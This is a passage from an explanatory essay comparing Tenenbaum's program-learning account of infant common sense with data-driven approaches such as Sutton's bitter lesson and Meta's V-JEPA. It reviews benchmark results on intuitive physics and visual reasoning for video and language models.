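### Why programs are hard to learn

Tenenbaum explained to his MIT audience that learning is missing because improving a program is much harder than training a neural network.

A network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A tiny change in a weight makes a tiny change in the network's error, so calculus can show which way to adjust it:

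new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Repeating this for all the weights at once moves the network downhill towards smaller errors. Programs have no such slope. Take the rule "if there is nothing under a block, it falls". Changing "nothing" to "something" reverses every prediction, and there is no rule halfway between the two. A program that is almost right may also do no better than one that is completely wrong, so a learner can't easily tell when it is getting close. Trying every program is impractical too. Even with only 20 symbols to choose from, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten symbols.

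Tenenbaum presented two partial solutions. EMPA, from Pedro Tsividis's doctoral research, learns simple video games by building a small program of their rules and choosing actions that will reveal what causes what. It usually scored about as well as a person over the first five minutes of play, while standard networks did little better than pressing buttons at random. DreamCoder, from Kevin Ellis's doctoral research, makes up practice problems and adds useful pieces of code to its programming language. It also trains a neural network to guess which pieces to try, which narrows the search. Both systems learn programs, but in small worlds such as games and line drawings, which are much less messy than the world a baby has to learn from.

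### Language models write the code

By 2026, large language models could write code, which made them another source of programs. In his *Daedalus* essay, Tenenbaum describes two ways he now uses them to write programs.

In rational meaning construction, a language model translates a description or question into a probabilistic program, and the program does the reasoning. Tenenbaum and his colleagues tried this on an earlier experiment in which people judged whether bumping a table would knock more red or more yellow blocks onto the floor. This time people read phrases such as "a tall stack of red blocks" instead of seeing the blocks. The language model turned each description into a simulation. According to Tenenbaum, averaging a few translations and a few runs of each predicted people's judgments almost as well as the original model had from images.

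Tenenbaum admits that in every field where such models predict people's reasoning well, scientists have written at least part of the code. Nobody writes the code for a human mind, so a full theory would have to explain how the mind gets its code.

The other method, called a model synthesis architecture, is meant to address this. Tyler Brooke-Wilson proposed it in his doctoral dissertation at MIT. On this theory, people build a small mental model for each situation, using only what seems relevant, and discard it afterwards, rather than carrying one huge model of the world in their heads.

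Tenenbaum's example is a series of canoe races. Val and Gale lose to Sam and Kay, and then Val and Harper beat Sam and Ness. The task is to work out how strong Sam is. A language model first turns the results and the question into code. It then suggests in plain English what might matter, for example that some athletes are stronger than others and that effort varies from race to race. Next it turns these suggestions into a probabilistic program, which calculates how strong Sam probably is.

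In a simplified version of the program, each athlete is equally likely to be strong or weak, the team with more strong members wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Winning the first race raises the chance that Sam is strong from 50% to 69%. Losing the second brings it back to 50%. If someone then mentions that Kay could barely stay awake in the first race, and the program counts Kay as no help, the chance that Sam is strong rises to 64%, because Sam won that race almost alone.

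Tenenbaum's team tested the prototype on surprises like this one. One group of people invented new facts that might affect a race, such as a stomach virus or an energy drink. Another group then judged the athletes' strength given those facts. Tenenbaum reports that the prototype came much closer to people's judgments than a language model reasoning alone. He gives no figures and calls the work preliminary.

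In this example, scientists did not have to specify in advance how a stomach virus affects a canoeist. But the system's information about viruses and canoes comes from a language model trained on text that adults wrote. A baby has no such text to learn from, so the prototype cannot explain how a baby gets its first programs. Tenenbaum says a language model is only one way to build this architecture, but it is the one his team has used.

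Participants in these experiments also read about situations that no infant could understand. Tenenbaum's argument still starts from infants, because they show that thinking can come before language, but these prototypes model how adults reason.

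## The case for learning common sense from data, and what tests show

Tenenbaum's newest prototypes get their knowledge of viruses and canoes from a language model, which learned it from text without anything like an infancy. If a model can learn that much from data, it might also be able to learn an infant's common sense that way.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on data is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods win by a large margin when they can use more computing power.

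Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if computing power will stay the same, so they improve a system by adding human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and systems that use it for search and learning eventually overtake those that rely on human knowledge. In chess, a computer using deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while most researchers had been trying to program human understanding of the game. In a DARPA speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

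Sutton also tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects and agents, because the complexity of these things is endless. These are almost exactly what Tenenbaum wants to build in. Sutton thinks a machine should contain methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made. The infant programme gives this view some support, since even the designers of the planner that nearly solved the Baby Intuitions Benchmark expected rules to get harder to write by hand in realistic settings.

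Sutton's examples are mostly fields where practice is easy to get and success is easy to score. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but a robot can't drop millions of real cups as easily. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which assumes that a pattern can be treated the same way wherever it appears in an image, so his own history doesn't support building in nothing. The dispute is therefore over how much to build in, and a few basic ideas about objects might not be too much. His argument is also about performance, and beating Kasparov did not explain how Kasparov thought.

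Matthew Botvinick and other researchers at DeepMind had made a milder version of the argument in 2017, when they commented on the proposal by Lake, Tenenbaum and their co-authors. The group included Peter Battaglia, who had led the study of block towers. They agreed that a human-like machine needs models of the world, but wanted it to build those models itself, with as little engineering by hand as possible, because nobody has ready-made models for most of real life. Lake and his co-authors replied that the disagreement was about where the ingredients of intelligence come from and what form they take.

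On performance, the results so far have favoured Sutton. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of the main university programming contest and has contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. It also lists a formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. None of these results required AI to go through an infant stage. But a system can prove theorems without knowing, as a baby does, that a ball hidden behind a screen still exists.

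### Learning physics from video

Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, takes a position between Sutton's and Tenenbaum's. Like Tenenbaum, he and his colleagues take infants as their model, but they want a machine to learn from video what infants know. In a talk on this work, *Learning to understand intuitive physics from natural videos*, Garrido urges AI researchers to focus on learning like humans and lists the ages at which children acquire each part of intuitive physics.

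DeepMind's PLATO, from 2022, was an early step in this direction. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, describe it as representing scenes as objects and learning from visual experience what behaviour to expect from them. Meta's V-JEPA has no components designed specifically for objects. It trains on videos with parts hidden. One network converts the video into a representation, a set of numbers that summarises its content, and another predicts the representation of the hidden parts. Because V-JEPA doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact flicker of leaves.

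In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA with violation of expectation. The network processes the start of a clip and predicts the representation of what follows. Its surprise is the distance between that prediction and the representation of what actually follows. As in AGENT, the network is correct when its surprise is higher for the impossible version of an event than for the possible one, and guessing would give 50%.

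V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, without any training on the test. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other tests. It did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but was close to chance when objects collided or passed through each other. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine does not need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. If they are right, programmers have one less reason to write that knowledge by hand. The result would not show how babies acquire it, which the 2016 proposal had left open.

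Four months later, some of the same researchers published a much harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. For example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and it either changes course or carries straight on. Going straight is possible only when the path is clear, so a system can't succeed just by preferring one kind of movement.

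| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Adults | – | 96.4% |

These scores favor the models, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several runs. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the simple scenes is therefore weak evidence that it understands realistic ones. But the models were compared with adults, and babies might also do badly. Eleven-month-olds who took the Baby Intuitions Benchmark showed reliable expectations on only two of its six tasks.

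### What the surprise signal measures

The old doubt about what babies' looking times measure also applies to measures of surprise in video networks, where it is easier to investigate.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball sometimes stopped at the height of the platform and sometimes kept falling. Stopping in mid-air and falling through the platform are physically impossible. On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher prediction error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform beneath it. Researchers who had tested only the gap would have concluded that the network understood that a ball needs support to stop falling.

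Xu and Cai marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then checked whether the prediction error was higher there. Partway through training, one of their networks got 66 of 150 pairs right by the usual measure. In 19 of those 66, the error at the marked place was not higher for the impossible event, so the network got those pairs right because of something elsewhere in the picture. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, add that an object that teleports also breaks simpler visual patterns found in ordinary video. A network could react to that even if it had learned nothing about objects.

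A low score can also understate what a model has learned. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested whether a small extra network could learn to tell possible from impossible events using V-JEPA 2's internal representations. On IntPhys 2, the simplest version of this network got 41% right, but one that could compare different moments in a video got 78%. V-JEPA 2 may therefore contain information about physics that its prediction error doesn't reflect, although the extra network may have learned some of the physics itself.

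### Training on what children see

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA, a video network, on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. V-JEPA 2, trained on about 3,700 times as much video, scored 52% in the same comparison. Su and colleagues suspect that watching is not enough and that a system may also need to know how its own movements change what it sees.

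Xu and Cai used a larger collection, about 868 hours of video from children aged 6 to 36 months. Their network scored near 50% on a set of tests designed for PLATO and reached only the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

A baby awake for ten hours a day would see 868 hours of the world in about three months. According to Garrido's list, infants come to understand at that age that objects don't appear from nowhere, so the amount of video is not obviously too small.

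The networks trained on children's videos may have failed because they had too little training, however. Xu and Cai estimate that Su and colleagues' network processed only about 260 hours of video in total. Garrido and colleagues trained one version of V-JEPA on just 128 hours of online tutorials, but replayed them until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, about 1,000 times as much as Su and colleagues' network. That version scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys. The networks trained on children's videos might also do better with more replay, so their failure doesn't show that the videos lack the necessary information. IntPhys 2 can't settle this, because even the version of V-JEPA trained on tutorials scored only 54% on it.

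### Where language models go wrong

The most capable AI systems are language models that also accept images, and in early tests these models were weak in the kinds of abilities infants have. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) reports that 230 models did worse on abilities that appear early in childhood than on advanced ones. Increasing model size also improved the early abilities less than the advanced ones. In January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-4V could interpret pictures fairly well but fell short of people in intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. AI companies have since replaced these models several times.

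The clearest weakness in newer models is visual perception. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or matching an object to its shadow. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, about 20 points below six-year-olds, while adults scored 94.1%. The gap between models and people was wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), whose tasks include counting the regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%.

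Neither test measures what infants know, despite the name BabyVision. No baby can count regions or follow written instructions, and Chen and colleagues compared the models with children aged 3 to 12.

Humanity's First Exam, released by Google researchers in November 2026, covers a wider range of easy questions, including arithmetic, logic and vision. Its 544 questions come in groups of four similar ones. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every question in a group correctly on every try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

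Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions around an item that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It is also a poor test of infant common sense, since only 16 of the 544 questions concern gravity, hidden objects and other everyday physics.

Models now do almost as well as people when the information comes as text. SimpleBench consists of trick questions about everyday situations, including where things end up and how people behave. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's creators have since crossed out their claim that people outperform every model.

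### Tenenbaum's examples today

Tenenbaum often illustrates AI's limits with simple tasks that it fails. In autumn 2024, he showed an MIT audience a CAPTCHA, an image of distorted text that websites use to check that a visitor is human. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the audience easily read the word "uncertainty", while an AI system answered "CAPTCHA" and said it was highly certain. This is a weak example for a proposal about infants, because infants can't read. It is also two years old, so it tells us little about the models of December 2026.

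In his *Daedalus* essay, Tenenbaum points out that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard math contest for American high-school students, but scored below 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap, given how well the best ones did on Humanity's First Exam. Contests for young children also tend to rely on pictures, so the low score may reflect trouble with vision more than with math. A year earlier, his example was that OpenAI's o1 could not play tic-tac-toe.

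Tenenbaum's 2022 claim that no robot could stack cups as an eighteen-month-old does is harder to check with a test score. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) extended Meta's video model to planning and used it to make robot arms pick up and place objects. The boy in Tenenbaum's video also had to deal with a stuck stack, and nobody had given him an image of the result to aim for. The 2025 results therefore don't refute Tenenbaum's claim, but they don't show that it still held at the end of 2026 either.

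### Missing knowledge, weak vision or too little data

Tenenbaum says such uneven performance should surprise nobody, because scaling starts with mechanisms that are "dumb-by-design" and only learn to predict patterns. He expects fewer strange gaps in a system that builds on a basic understanding, as a child does.

Tenenbaum's explanation fits the evidence, but uneven training is a simpler one. Companies also train models to reason, and mathematics and programming are convenient for this because computers can check many of the answers. A system that practises some skills far more than others will have uneven abilities however it started. Tenenbaum's explanation also doesn't predict which easy tasks a model will fail.

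If language models lacked an infant's understanding of objects and people, they would probably struggle with everyday situations described in words as well as those shown in pictures. The SimpleBench results suggest that the best models mostly don't. *Lost in Perception* (2026) tests the role of vision more directly. When models failed to solve a problem from a picture, it gave them the relevant facts from the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61% of the physics problems it had got wrong. Four openly available models solved only 7% to 19%, so their main problem was reasoning. These were school-style problems, and all five models are well behind the best of late 2026.

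But weak vision and missing infant knowledge are hard to separate. An infant's understanding of objects includes picking them out from the background and keeping track of them when they move out of sight. Some of the models' worst failures in BabyVision were in tracking and in imagining three-dimensional shapes. A model that reads "the ball rolled behind the screen" doesn't have to pick out the ball or track it, so it could do well on written questions and still lack an ability that babies use to make sense of what they see.

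More training is helping language models. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks chosen to expose weaknesses, GPT-5.5 scored 13 to 19 points higher than GPT-5 on three groups of tasks. But in *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), models were still consistently weak on visual questions that people find easy. There is less evidence that data alone will be enough for video networks, since training on thousands of times more video barely improved their scores on IntPhys 2. Better results may depend on a different way of learning, such as acting on objects as well as watching them. Machines would then learn more like babies do, but no one would have to program a baby's knowledge by hand.
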